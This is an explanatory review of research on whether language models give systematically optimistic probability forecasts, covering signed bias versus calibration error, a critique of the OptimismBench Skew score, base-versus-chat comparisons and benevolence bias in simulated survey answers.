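The team cut each conversation off at a random point and added a line about the setting. For a direct forecast, the model then wrote down a percentage. Many prompts also gave an average as a starting point, such as a statement that about 50% of these conversations end in a personal attack. This average was accurate in some prompts, but the team deliberately set it too low or too high in others. For the camping and charity conversations, the team inverted the forecasts afterwards, so a 70% chance of a donation became a 30% chance of a refusal.

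### Signed bias and calibration error

Sicilia and colleagues measured signed bias:

signed bias = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the forecast for conversation i, and oᵢ is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose 30 of 100 conversations end badly. The table compares two invented forecasters, both of whom give higher chances of a bad ending to the conversations that do end badly.

| Forecaster | Average forecast, 30 that ended badly | Average forecast, 70 that ended well | Average, all 100 | Signed bias |
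|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 51% | 21% | 30% | 0 |
| Too hopeful | 40% | 10% | 19% | −11 points |

The unbiased forecaster was too low by 49 points on the 30 bad endings and too high by 21 points on the 70 good ones. These errors balance, because 30 × 49 equals 70 × 21. The hopeful forecaster was too low by 60 points and too high by 10, which do not balance. The calculation has to include every conversation to show this bias. On the bad endings alone, both forecasters look too optimistic, as would any forecaster who is less than certain, and on the good endings alone, the hopeful forecaster looks like the better of the two.

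Researchers more often report expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they group forecasts of similar size and compare each group's average forecast with how often the outcome occurred. They then average the gaps, ignoring whether each is positive or negative and giving larger groups more weight. The next table shows three ways to get the same ECE on the 100 conversations.

| Forecasts of a bad ending | Signed bias | ECE |
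|---|---|---|
| 19% for all 100 | −11 | 11 |
| 41% for all 100 | +11 | 11 |
| 19% for 50 and 41% for 50, with 15 bad endings in each half | 0 | 11 |

An ECE of 11 is therefore compatible with optimism, pessimism or neither. A low ECE doesn't rule out a positive skew either if the questions mix good and bad outcomes. Suppose a model gives every event a 30% chance, but 41% of the bad events happen and 19% of the good ones do. With equal numbers of each, 30% of all events happen, so the ECE and the overall signed bias are both zero, even though the model underestimates bad events and overestimates good ones by 11 points each.

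### Results for GPT-4 and Llama 2

Sicilia and colleagues report the following signed biases for direct forecasts, in percentage points. For bad outcomes, a negative number means the model's forecasts were too optimistic.

| Model | Bad outcomes | All eight outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −11 | −1.1 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | −5.6 | −1.3 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | −0.4 | −2.7 |
| Zephyr 7B | −10.6 | +1.8 |
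| A 1B model trained in Zephyr's style | +3.5 | +6.5 |

In one example, Wikipedia editors disagreed about how much detail an article needed. GPT-4 gave a 25% chance of a personal attack, Llama-2-chat 70B gave 60%, and an attack followed.

The much smaller bias across all eight outcomes (−1.1) may not mean that GPT-4 was wrong about bad endings in particular, because errors in opposite directions may have cancelled. The second column apparently uses the outcomes as the model forecast them, which include a donation and two happy campers. If GPT-4 was 11 points too hopeful in each of the four emotional collections, it underestimated attacks by 11 points and overestimated donations and happy campers by 11, and those errors cancel in the average. Separate figures for each collection would show whether this happened.

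### Other reasons for a hopeful forecast

A model may tend to answer "yes" or "no" whatever the question. If it tends towards "no", it will seem optimistic when asked about a personal attack and pessimistic when asked about a donation. Asking about both an attack and a civil ending for the same conversations separates this tendency from optimism. If a model's forecasts are 6 points too low for an attack and 16 points too high for a civil ending, the average of the two errors (+5) is its tendency towards "yes", and half the difference between them (11) is its optimism. *OptimismBench*, a 2026 benchmark, uses a similar pair of questions to test for optimism without data on actual outcomes.

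Sicilia and colleagues never asked about both outcomes of one conversation, but they asked about a bad outcome in two of their four emotional collections and a good outcome in the other two. A habit of giving probabilities that are too high or too low would cancel out if it were equally strong in all four, so it can't easily explain GPT-4's −11. The same cancellation can hide very poor forecasts. With Llama-2-chat 70B, the team tried an implicit forecast, the probability that the model's next word is "yes". The signed bias was +3.6 for bad outcomes but −49.4 across all eight collections. Most likely the model hardly ever gave "yes" much probability, which made its forecasts look far too hopeful about attacks and far too gloomy about donations. The +3.6 is probably what remained after those errors cancelled, so it is weak evidence about optimism.

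Some models have a strong habit of answering "yes" or "no". *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) scores this habit from −1, for a model that always answers "no", to +1, for one that always answers "yes". GPT-4o scored −0.6, the newer GPT-5.4 scored +0.2, and another model reached +0.8. Accuracy corrected for the habit was close to the 50% expected from guessing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that the direction of the habit varies by model.

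Hedging, or keeping forecasts near 50%, leads a model to overestimate rare outcomes. This can look like pessimism when the rare outcome is bad, such as bankruptcy in a sample of healthy firms, or optimism when it is good, such as a start-up becoming famous. A study can't distinguish hedging from pessimism if the bad outcome is always the rare one. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) includes 65 betting markets on whether Russia would capture territory in Ukraine, of which only 3 resolved "yes". Prices on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, overestimated captures by 3.5 points on average, and language models also tended to overestimate them. With so few captures, nearly any hedged forecast would have been too high.

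Researchers can separate hedging from a lean in one direction by fitting a line to the log odds:

log odds of the event = a × (log odds of the forecast) + b

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses this model for human judgments. When a is above 1, the forecasts are too close to 50%, and when b is not zero, they lean towards one answer. Suppose events forecast at 29% happen 12% of the time. Hedging alone (a of about 2.2, b of zero) could explain that, and events forecast at 71% should then happen 88% of the time. A lean towards "yes" alone (a of 1, b of about −1.1) could also explain it, but events forecast at 71% should then happen only 45% of the time. Distinguishing the two explanations therefore requires forecasts from both ends of the scale.

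If about half of the conversations ended in a personal attack, as the prompt suggests, hedging probably doesn't explain the errors about attacks, because a pull towards 50% would barely change the average forecast. But most online discussions surely don't end in a personal attack, so a model that relied on how people usually behave would underestimate attacks in this collection while being right about Wikipedia and Reddit in general. Giving the model the correct average should reduce the error. GPT-4's published bias of −11 combines different kinds of prompt, so it would help to know its bias on the prompts that included the correct average.

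### Was preference training the cause?

Sicilia and colleagues suggest that RLHF may lead models to underestimate emotional conflict because annotators presumably find such conflict undesirable. Their comparisons don't test this explanation, because every model in the study had already been trained as a chat assistant. They included no base models and no versions trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences.

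The available results don't form a clear pattern. Meta used RLHF for both Llama-2-chat models, yet the larger one's forecasts of bad outcomes were 5.6 points too optimistic and the smaller one's only 0.4. Sicilia and colleagues say Zephyr was distilled, meaning that it learned from the outputs of larger models, and suggest that it picked up the bias from them. But the 1B model trained in the same style had the opposite bias. Small models may forecast too poorly for a consistent bias to appear.

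Annotators who reject a hostile reply aren't rejecting a forecast that two other people will become hostile. For preference training to cause this bias, a model would therefore have to generalise from avoiding hostile language to assigning hostility a low probability. This is possible, and testing a base model would be the natural first step.

Forecasting tools can be too optimistic without any preference training. PREDICT is a calculator that doctors use to estimate survival after breast cancer. *PREDICT version 3.1 overestimates survival in older women with breast cancer* compares the calculator's forecasts with what happened to the patients. PREDICT forecast an average five-year survival of 81.6%, but only 74.4% of the women survived that long. The forecasts were nearly right for women with no other illnesses and 34 percentage points too high for those with five or more. Forecasts can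 therefore be too optimistic on average because they lack information about who is at risk.

Training on real outcomes can reduce a model's bias on bad outcomes. When Sicilia and colleagues trained Zephyr further on how conversations had ended, this bias went from −10.6 to +0.2 with direct forecasts and +1.5 with implicit ones. However, its bias across all eight outcomes grew in size, from +1.8 to −6.8 and −9.1 respectively.

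### Newer models and resolved questions

The clearest recent measurements of direction come from questions on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three models 568 questions whose answers were already known. On average, GPT-4o's forecasts were 11.8 points too high, those of a Claude Sonnet model 7.1 points and those of Gemini 1.5 Pro 14.0 points. The ECE figures were 11.5, 7.9 and 14.9. When ECE and signed bias are this close, nearly all of the calibration error runs in one direction. (By the standard calculation, ECE can't be smaller than the bias, so GPT-4o's figures must involve some rounding or a different method.)

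These models leaned towards "yes", but Spiro did not separate questions where "yes" is good news, such as one about a new vaccine, from questions where it is bad news, such as one about a war. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models leaned towards good news. Spiro mentions RLHF, shared training data and similar designs as possible reasons why the models make similar errors, but did not test any of these explanations. GPT-4o leaned towards "yes" here but strongly towards "no" on the scientific questions, so even a single model's answering habit can depend on the task.

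Metaculus found the same lean in its tournament for forecasting bots in the third quarter of 2024. When the best bots gave an event a 29% chance, it happened 12% of the time, and on their five worst questions they gave 70–75% to events that did not happen. Hedging alone would not produce forecasts that high. A quarter later, Metaculus found the top bot well calibrated, so the lean wasn't universal.

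By spring 2026 the difference between the ten best bots and a team of professional forecasters was not statistically significant, according to Metaculus. It doesn't report the direction of the remaining errors. About 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", and the prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. That advice would tend to offset a lean towards "yes", so even an unbiased result might not reflect the models' own tendencies. In a review of its earlier analyses, Metaculus (2026) reports that a statistical correction still improved bots' forecasts, which means the forecasts contained systematic errors. It doesn't report whether they were too optimistic.

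Other tests of newer models use measures that don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without any news or background. On events after the models' training, four Claude models from 2025 had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Always forecasting the average frequency would have scored 0.216. Adding a uniform bias of 11 points to an otherwise unbiased forecaster raises its Brier score by only 0.11², or about 0.012. The Claude models beat the simple forecast by 0.024 to 0.033, so they could have had a bias as large as GPT-4's and still beaten it.

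*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports expected calibration errors from 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 39.5 for the worst model, and describes all the models as overconfident. A model can be overconfident without being optimistic. For example, a model that is 95% sure of a bankruptcy that never happens is overconfident and too pessimistic.

Forecasts of share returns are easier to interpret, because a high return is good news for the shareholder. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) found that GPT-4's forecasts were significantly higher than the returns that followed, and suggested that the model may have learned optimism from its training text. Models also predict that recent returns will continue. In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), an extra percentage point of return in the latest month raised the next forecast by about 0.39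 percentage points. This would make forecasts too high after a good month and too low after a bad one. It probably doesn't fully explain GPT-4's errors, because its forecasts were also higher than the shares' average past returns.

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) steered a model by changing the strength of an internal feature associated with positive sentiment while the model read company news and predicted whether the share price would rise or fall. The paper presents this as a way to reduce optimism bias. The experiment connects positive sentiment inside the model to its forecasts, much as Anthropic's steering experiments connected it to flattery, but doesn't show that preference training caused the bias.

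In medicine, language models sometimes err toward pessimism instead. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compares a language model with intensive-care specialists at predicting a dangerous loss of blood flow after a bleed around the brain. The model tended to overestimate the risk, and it rated patients as low-risk much less often than the specialists did, even among patients who never developed the complication. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, a review, describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 was more pessimistic about recovery from depression than experts were. The experiment didn't check either forecast against actual outcomes, so the experts may have been too hopeful.

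The wording of the request can also change a model's forecasts considerably. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), a prompt that asked for the forecast as a story led two Claude Sonnet models to give about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* reports that models' predictions of deaths in intensive care differed greatly between prompts. A tendency to forecast too high or too low, measured with one prompt, may therefore not apply to the same model in ordinary use.

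It is unclear whether the hopeful skew that Sicilia and colleagues found persists in 2026 models. The studies that report signed errors mostly cover older models or don't distinguish good news from bad, and the studies of newer models mostly don't report the sign. Researchers could use much of the existing data to check this by labeling each resolved question by whether "yes" would be good news, then calculating the signed bias separately for good and bad outcomes. Rerunning the conversation test on a current chat model and its base model would also help identify the cause.

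## OptimismBench: asking for the chance of success and the chance of failure

Most questions people ask a chat model about the future have no recorded outcome, so nobody can calculate a signed bias for the answers. *OptimismBench*, which Seonglae Cho and Adriano Koshiyama released in July 2026, instead compares a model's separate answers about success and failure.

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each about everyday life, studying, work projects, business, public policy and health habits. In one of them, a student facing a final exam has attended most classes but finds some topics unfamiliar. One prompt asks for the chance that the student passes, and a separate prompt with the same scenario asks for the chance that the student does not pass. The model answers with a whole number from 0 to 100, and each model answered every question at least five times. A score called Skew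 combines the two answers:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

If the two answers add up to 100, Skew is 0. Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. They tested 16 models from eight developers, and 14 had positive average scores, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from Zhipu. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative averages, at −5.1 and −7.7, although Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. All 16 scores were statistically significant. Cho and Koshiyama left out answers of exactly 50, which they treated as refusals, but including them changed no score by more than 1.3 points.

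The formula for Skew measures something other than optimism. If it did measure optimism, this result would be some of the best evidence for a positive skew in recent models.

### What the score measures

Without the brackets, the formula is:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Both answers enter it in the same way, so swapping them changes nothing.

| P(success) | P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|
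| 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 80 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | +20 |
| 50 | 70 | +20 |
| 70 | 15 | −15 |

If the true chance of success is 50%, the first forecaster is 30 points too hopeful and the second is 30 points too gloomy, but both score 0. The last row comes from the paper's own abstract, which describes a model that rates a startup's success at 70% and its failure at 15%. Most readers would call that forecast hopeful, but its score is negative. (The two answers may even be consistent, because a startup can survive without succeeding. The exam question avoids this problem, since a student either passes or doesn't.)

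Cho and Koshiyama applied the formula as printed, without first reversing the failure answers (recording a 20 as an 80). In a worked example in their appendix, GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing. They calculate 72 − (100 − 20) = −8 and describe the pair as pessimistic. The average answers they report for six models also give the published scores when put into the formula. The score would make sense if they had reversed the failure answers, because skew would then equal P(success) minus P(failure), which does depend on which outcome the model favours.

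A little algebra shows what two such answers can reveal. Let t be the true chance of success. The error on the success question is P(success) − t, and the error on the failure question is P(failure) − (100 − t). Adding the errors cancels t and leaves exactly Skew. Without knowing t, a researcher can therefore tell whether a model overstates the two outcomes taken together. Optimism, as with the forecasts of personal attacks, is half the difference between the errors:

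optimism = ½ × (error on success − error on failure) = ½ × (P(success) + 100 − P(failure)) − t

The first part of the result is the model's combined estimate of success, which is the average of its direct estimate and 100% minus its estimate of failure. This time the true chance of success, t, doesn't cancel, so a combined estimate of 60% is too high if t is 50% and too low if t is 70%.

Two models that answer the same questions can still be compared, because t is the same for both. The next table uses the average answers Cho and Koshiyama report from a pilot with five runs per question. The last column is calculated from those averages.

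| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Combined estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | 49.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | 46.7 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | 51.3 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | 46.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | 47.3 |

Three of the models with positive scores (GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1) rated failure as more likely than success. Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest Skew of all 16 models, but its combined estimate was slightly more optimistic than Haiku's or Gemini Pro's. The six combined estimates differ by only five points, and some of that may be noise, but they don't suggest that Sonnet is unusually pessimistic. It gives lower numbers than the others to both success and failure.

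Cho and Koshiyama partly concede this. They attribute GPT-5.4-mini's positive score to "joint inflation rather than directional optimism". But they say that Sonnet underestimates opportunities and that, because its average for failure was close to 50, it is nearly accurate about risks. That assumes the right average is 50, though nobody knows how often these invented students and shopkeepers would succeed.

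Skew adds two answers, so it also makes differences between models look larger than they are. On the health scenarios, GPT-5.4-mini scored +19.9 and Sonnet −10.2. Cho and Koshiyama describe this as a 30-point difference in the answers to one question about an exercise routine, but the average difference per answer is about 15 points.

### Findings that survive, and some that don't

The results show that models often give inconsistent answers to complementary questions, and that each model has its own tendency. The direction of the inconsistency stayed the same under three versions of the instructions and two randomness settings. It was also similar across languages. Among 17 models that answered in six languages, scores had a standard deviation of 7.2 points between models and only 1.5 points between languages for the same model. Cho and Koshiyama infer that models don't inherit the differences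 in positivity that researchers have found between human languages. But the score can't detect positivity, so these results are not evidence for or against that inference.

When a scenario stated the odds, such as a graduate programme that admits 25% of applicants, every model repeated the figure and the average offset was zero. This shows that the models can handle complementary percentages and that the inconsistency arises when they have to estimate the odds themselves. It doesn't show that they are free of optimism on such questions, because they only had to copy a number.

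More recent results suggest that good evidence may be enough to make models' answers consistent, even without stated odds. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, short records such as an inspection log or a news source's past accuracy. The models had to work out the probabilities themselves, sometimes from vague words like "usually". When separate questions covered all the possibilities, the median set of answers added up to within two percentage points of 100%. The two studies used different models, so it is unclear whether the records helped or newer models are more consistent.

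Two of the robustness checks in *OptimismBench* prove less than they seem to. In one, Cho and Koshiyama changed the person in the scenario from a stranger to "you" or to a close friend asking for advice. Skew changed by less than 2 points in both models they tested, and they conclude that sycophancy isn't the cause. But a model could give a stranger's shop a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, then give a friend's shop 80% and 20%. Skew would be 0 both times, even though the model favoured the friend by 20 points.

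In the other check, they warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and told it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by only 3.6 points, which they take as evidence that a warning can't remove the bias. But a model that corrected for optimism would lower its estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure, so its average estimate and its Skew could both stay the same.

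The scores changed sign when Cho and Koshiyama asked for recommendations. In a pilot with seven models and ten scenarios, each model rated from 0 to 100 how strongly it would recommend an action and, separately, an alternative such as waiting. Six models scored between −13 and −70. The paper describes this as caution, but a cautious model would rate the action low and the alternative high, and ratings of 20 and 80 give a score of 0. Llama 3.3 70B scored −69.6, so its two ratings added up to about 30, and on average it recommended neither option. This may be because the options aren't true opposites. For example, a council could amend a bike-lane plan instead of approving it in its current form or postponing it for further study.

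Wording can change a model's advice even when the prompt states the odds. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 high-stakes decisions, such as choices about medical treatment and investments. They stated the same odds either as a gain (a 60% chance of a favourable outcome) or as a loss (a 40% chance of not achieving it). The models could recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and their recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of comparisons. Only 0.6% were direct reversals between "yes" and "no". The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording.

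These results raise a further difficulty for *OptimismBench*, which usually describes failure using the word "not". If a model reacts to the negative wording itself, its answers about failure and success will differ for a reason unrelated to optimism. Correcting the formula would not remove this problem.

### Base and chat models

To see what post-training does, Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven base models with the chat models built from them.

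| Model | Base Skew | Chat Skew | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
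| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

Post-training lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs and raised it in all four Llama pairs. The paper describes the Qwen result as a reduction in bias, but two of the five scores ended further from zero than they started. Across all eleven pairs, post-training made the answers more consistent in five and less consistent in six.

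Many of the base models' answers were unusable. The instructions ran to about 1,000 tokens and required a reply in JSON, a format for structured data that base models aren't trained to produce on request. Only 58–63% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models were readable, and about 11% of those from Mistral's. For the other base models, at least 91% were readable. According to Cho and Koshiyama, unreadable Llama answers were about equally common for both kinds of outcome, but they could still differ from the readable ones in other ways. But missing answers can't explain the whole Llama pattern, because the two smallest Llama models gave mostly readable answers and changed the most.

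Post-training therefore probably affects how far a model overstates or understates both outcomes, and the direction varies by developer. The evidence is weaker than eleven independent pairs would provide, because models from the same family share much of their training. The pairs also don't separate the effects of preference training from those of training on demonstrations. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Qwen's training gave more weight to truthfulness and Llama's to helpfulness.

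These figures don't show whether post-training made any model more hopeful. Cho and Koshiyama say they have released all the responses, which may be enough to find out. Anyone could use them to calculate the combined estimate of success for each base model and its chat version. Both versions answer questions about the same students and shops, so the unknown true chance is the same for both. A higher estimate from the chat version would therefore mean that post-training had made it more hopeful.

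Other comparisons of base and chat models measure calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies chat models' overconfidence when assessing their own answers as one cause. The probabilities in this work are about whether the model's answer is correct, which is unrelated to whether an event is good or bad.

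The same paper cites earlier evidence that the confidence chat models state in words is better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to possible answers. For base models, researchers usually rely on the assigned probabilities, which are generally well calibrated. Asking both kinds of model to write down a number, as *OptimismBench* does, may therefore put the base model at a disadvantage.

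### Consistent answers can still be wrong

Two earlier papers made almost the same comparison to measure inconsistency rather than optimism. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 175 forecasting questions and their negations. The paper measured |P(A) − (1 − P(not A))|, which is Skew without its sign, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) divides this gap by a term that shrinks as forecasts approach 0% or 100%, so a gap of a few points counts for more near those extremes. Skew's sign also shows whether a model's two probabilities add up to more or less than 100%.

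A forecaster's two answers can be consistent and still be wrong. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of someone who expects a fair coin to land heads 60% of the time and tails 40%. But if the answers are inconsistent, at least one of them must be wrong. If Skew is +16, the errors on the two questions must add up to at least 16 points, whatever the true chance is.

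Potash measured consistency and accuracy separately, using questions with exact answers. In one kind of question, a model estimated the chance that a textile plant would close, given conflicting reports from several news sources. In separate prompts, it estimated the chance that one of the sources was careful, and the chance of closure if that source was careful or if it was careless. These last three answers together imply a chance of closure, which should match the direct estimate. Even when the two matched closely, the direct estimates were off by the equivalent of about 5 to 10 percentage points near the middle of the scale, so consistent answers still need checking. Strong disagreement is a useful warning, because the average error was then 2.2 to 4.8 times as large.

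Models can also be consistent in one respect and much less so in another. Cho and Koshiyama tested five models and found that they rated two events together as likelier than one of them alone in at most 10% of cases. The models were much worse at responding to accumulating evidence. When each new piece of evidence should have moved an estimate in one direction, the estimate moved the other way in 28–33% of the English comparisons.

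### Saying yes and giving high numbers

A model that overstates whichever outcome the question mentions seems to resemble people with acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content. But when models answer yes-or-no questions, they can be biased toward "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models questions about legal texts. Some offered a neutral choice, such as "valid" or "void", and others asked for a yes or no. In English, every model gave more answers equivalent to "no" in the yes-or-no version, with increases of between 31% and 203%.

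Braun then asked the models whether they disagreed with a statement, so that "no" meant agreement. Four of the five still gave more "no" answers than expected from the neutral version. The models apparently favoured the word "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement, although German and Polish showed no clear pattern. *OptimismBench* misdescribes this study as measuring a bias towards "yes" in four models. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds a preference for "no" and attributes it more to the format of the answer than to its content.

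The habit of saying "no" and the habit of giving high percentages are evidently different, so researchers need to measure both in the format they plan to use. Hedging, or moving estimates towards a middle value, is a third habit. If a model moves every estimate a third of the way towards 50, then 80 and 20 become 70 and 30, which still add up to 100. If it moves them a third of the way towards 60, they become about 73 and 33, and Skew is about +7. A model could therefore get a positive score simply because its default answer is slightly above 50, even if it has no preference for good outcomes.

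### Changing only whether the event is welcome

Psychologists studying wishful thinking faced a similar problem. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that people can overestimate the chance of a good outcome for reasons other than wanting it. They may be badly informed, or they may use the probability scale in a way that inflates their estimates for any event, good or bad. The review therefore includes only experiments that varied how desirable an outcome was and gave participants no real control over it.

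Many of these experiments used cards. In 1951 Marks showed children packs containing known proportions of picture cards. With some packs, drawing a picture won a point, and with others it lost a point. When only 10% of the cards were pictures, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose a point. In 1953 Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found a much smaller effect. Across all the packs, 61% expected a marked card when it would win points and 48% when it would lose them. The proportions of marked cards were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from whether the card won or lost points.

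The effect depends on whether people are asked to predict an outcome or judge how likely it is. Krizan and Windschitl combined results from 12 groups of adults who predicted an outcome and found that making it desirable more than doubled the odds of predicting it (an odds ratio of 2.26). In nine groups who judged how likely the outcome was, the average effect was almost exactly zero. *The desirability bias in predictions* (2010) suggests that people often judge the odds realistically, but when a prediction feels like a guess, they guess the outcome they want. A language model might likewise give sensible percentages and still predict too many good outcomes, so a good test would ask for both percentages and predictions.

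The same approach would work for models. Suppose a model reads a week of rainfall and river measurements, then estimates the chance that the river will rise above two metres by Friday. In one version of the prompt, a rafting company needs high water for a trip, and in the other, a farmer needs low water to keep a field dry. Neither the company nor the farmer can affect the river, so the estimates should be the same. The table gives invented estimates for both "will rise" and "will not rise" for a river with a 40% chance of rising above two metres.

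| Model's bias | Rafters: rises | Rafters: doesn't rise | Farmer: rises | Farmer: doesn't rise | Skew | Effect of being welcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Overstates everything | 50 | 70 | 50 | 70 | +20 | 0 |
| Optimism | 50 | 50 | 30 | 70 | 0 | +20 |
| Both | 60 | 60 | 40 | 80 | +20 | +20 |

The last column is the estimated chance that the river will rise, given when the rafters want it to, minus the estimate given when the farmer doesn't. This difference identifies the optimistic model, while skew misses it and flags the model that merely gives high numbers. Researchers can calculate the difference without knowing the true chance or waiting until Friday for the outcome. Because both estimates use identical wording for the event, a reaction to "not" can't create a difference.

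The measurements would have to leave room for judgement, because a model given "a 40% chance" will probably repeat it. The story must also not contain extra evidence. For example, a rafting company that has already sold tickets may have seen a promising forecast, which would justify a higher estimate. The rafters and the farmer should be strangers to the user, since a model might otherwise give a more hopeful estimate out of sycophancy.

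An earlier test, in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), includes both good and bad events, but it compares a model's estimates for an abstract person with its estimates for itself. Those estimates can differ for reasons other than optimism. A language model can't catch flu, so it would be correct to give itself a lower chance than it gives a person. The river test changes only the person's stake. Researchers could run the river test on a model after each stage of training to find out where optimism appears.

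## Survey answers given in place of people

Surveys are slow and expensive, and fewer people agree to take part in them than in the past, so some researchers give the questions to a language model instead. They describe a person to the model, such as a slightly liberal man of 43 who doesn't go to church, and ask it to answer as he would. They repeat this for thousands of profiles drawn from a real population. This method is called silicon sampling. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), Ku, Liu and colleagues credit the idea to Argyle and colleagues, who used GPT-3 to reproduce patterns of opinion from an American election survey. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) lists behavioural experiments and product research among the later uses.

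Models are poor at predicting individuals' survey answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports an average correlation of only 0.20 between people's answers and those of models given detailed information about each person. This is acceptable for polling if the simulated answers have the right spread across the population, but a bias towards kindness would distort that spread.

Suppose a council plans a hostel for homeless people and wants to know how the neighbours will react. 70% would welcome it, 15% wouldn't mind and 15% would fight it. If a model simulating the neighbours gives 80%, 19% and 1%, the average answer is only slightly too positive, but the council will be unprepared for legal challenges from opponents. The model has to reproduce the opponents' views in a simulation, even though an assistant doesn't need to share them.

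### Personality tests

Early evidence came from questionnaires that models answered as themselves. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave models a 100-question personality test, with between one and 20 questions in each conversation (*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, 2024). GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing, conscientious, agreeable and open, and as less neurotic, when it got 20 questions at once than when it got them one at a time. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores, which is very large.

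The likely reason is that the models can recognize a test from a batch of questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions more than 90% of the time, and telling GPT-4 that it was taking one had about the same effect as showing it five questions. Rewording every question in the negative roughly halved the change, so a habit of agreeing with statements explains only part of it.

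Context alone can evidently make a model's answers more flattering, although the comparison doesn't show which set of answers is more accurate. In silicon sampling, the model answers survey questions in place of people, and its answers can be compared with those of real people.

### Benevolence bias

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of this kind in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*. They use "benevolence bias" to mean a lean towards the kinder, safer or more socially approved answer. They took questions from the World Values Survey, the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and an international study of how people choose between risky options. A language model rewrote each question to stand alone and assigned it to one of six categories of benevolence. Human experts then discarded the questions they thought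 it had misplaced, which left 406. The models answered these using the profiles of real respondents. The rewriting is a weakness because the respondents had answered the original wording.

The team ordered each question's options from least to most benevolent and calculated two scores. The first, Benevolence Tendency Bias (BTB), measures how far the average answer moves:

BTB = Σ (i/N) × (Fᵢ − Gᵢ)

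N is the number of options, i is an option's position in the order, and Fᵢ and Gᵢ are the shares of simulated and real respondents who chose option i. The table gives invented answers to a question about helping a neighbour.

| | Refuse | Probably refuse | Probably help | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Model | 5% | 15% | 40% | 40% |

BTB is (−0.05 × 0.25) + (−0.05 × 0.5) + (0.10 × 1), or about 0.06. The average answer moved up by a quarter of a step, as if one simulated respondent in four had chosen the next kinder option. Dividing by N makes a full step count as 0.25 on a question with four options but 0.1 on a question with ten, so long scales have less influence on the overall average.

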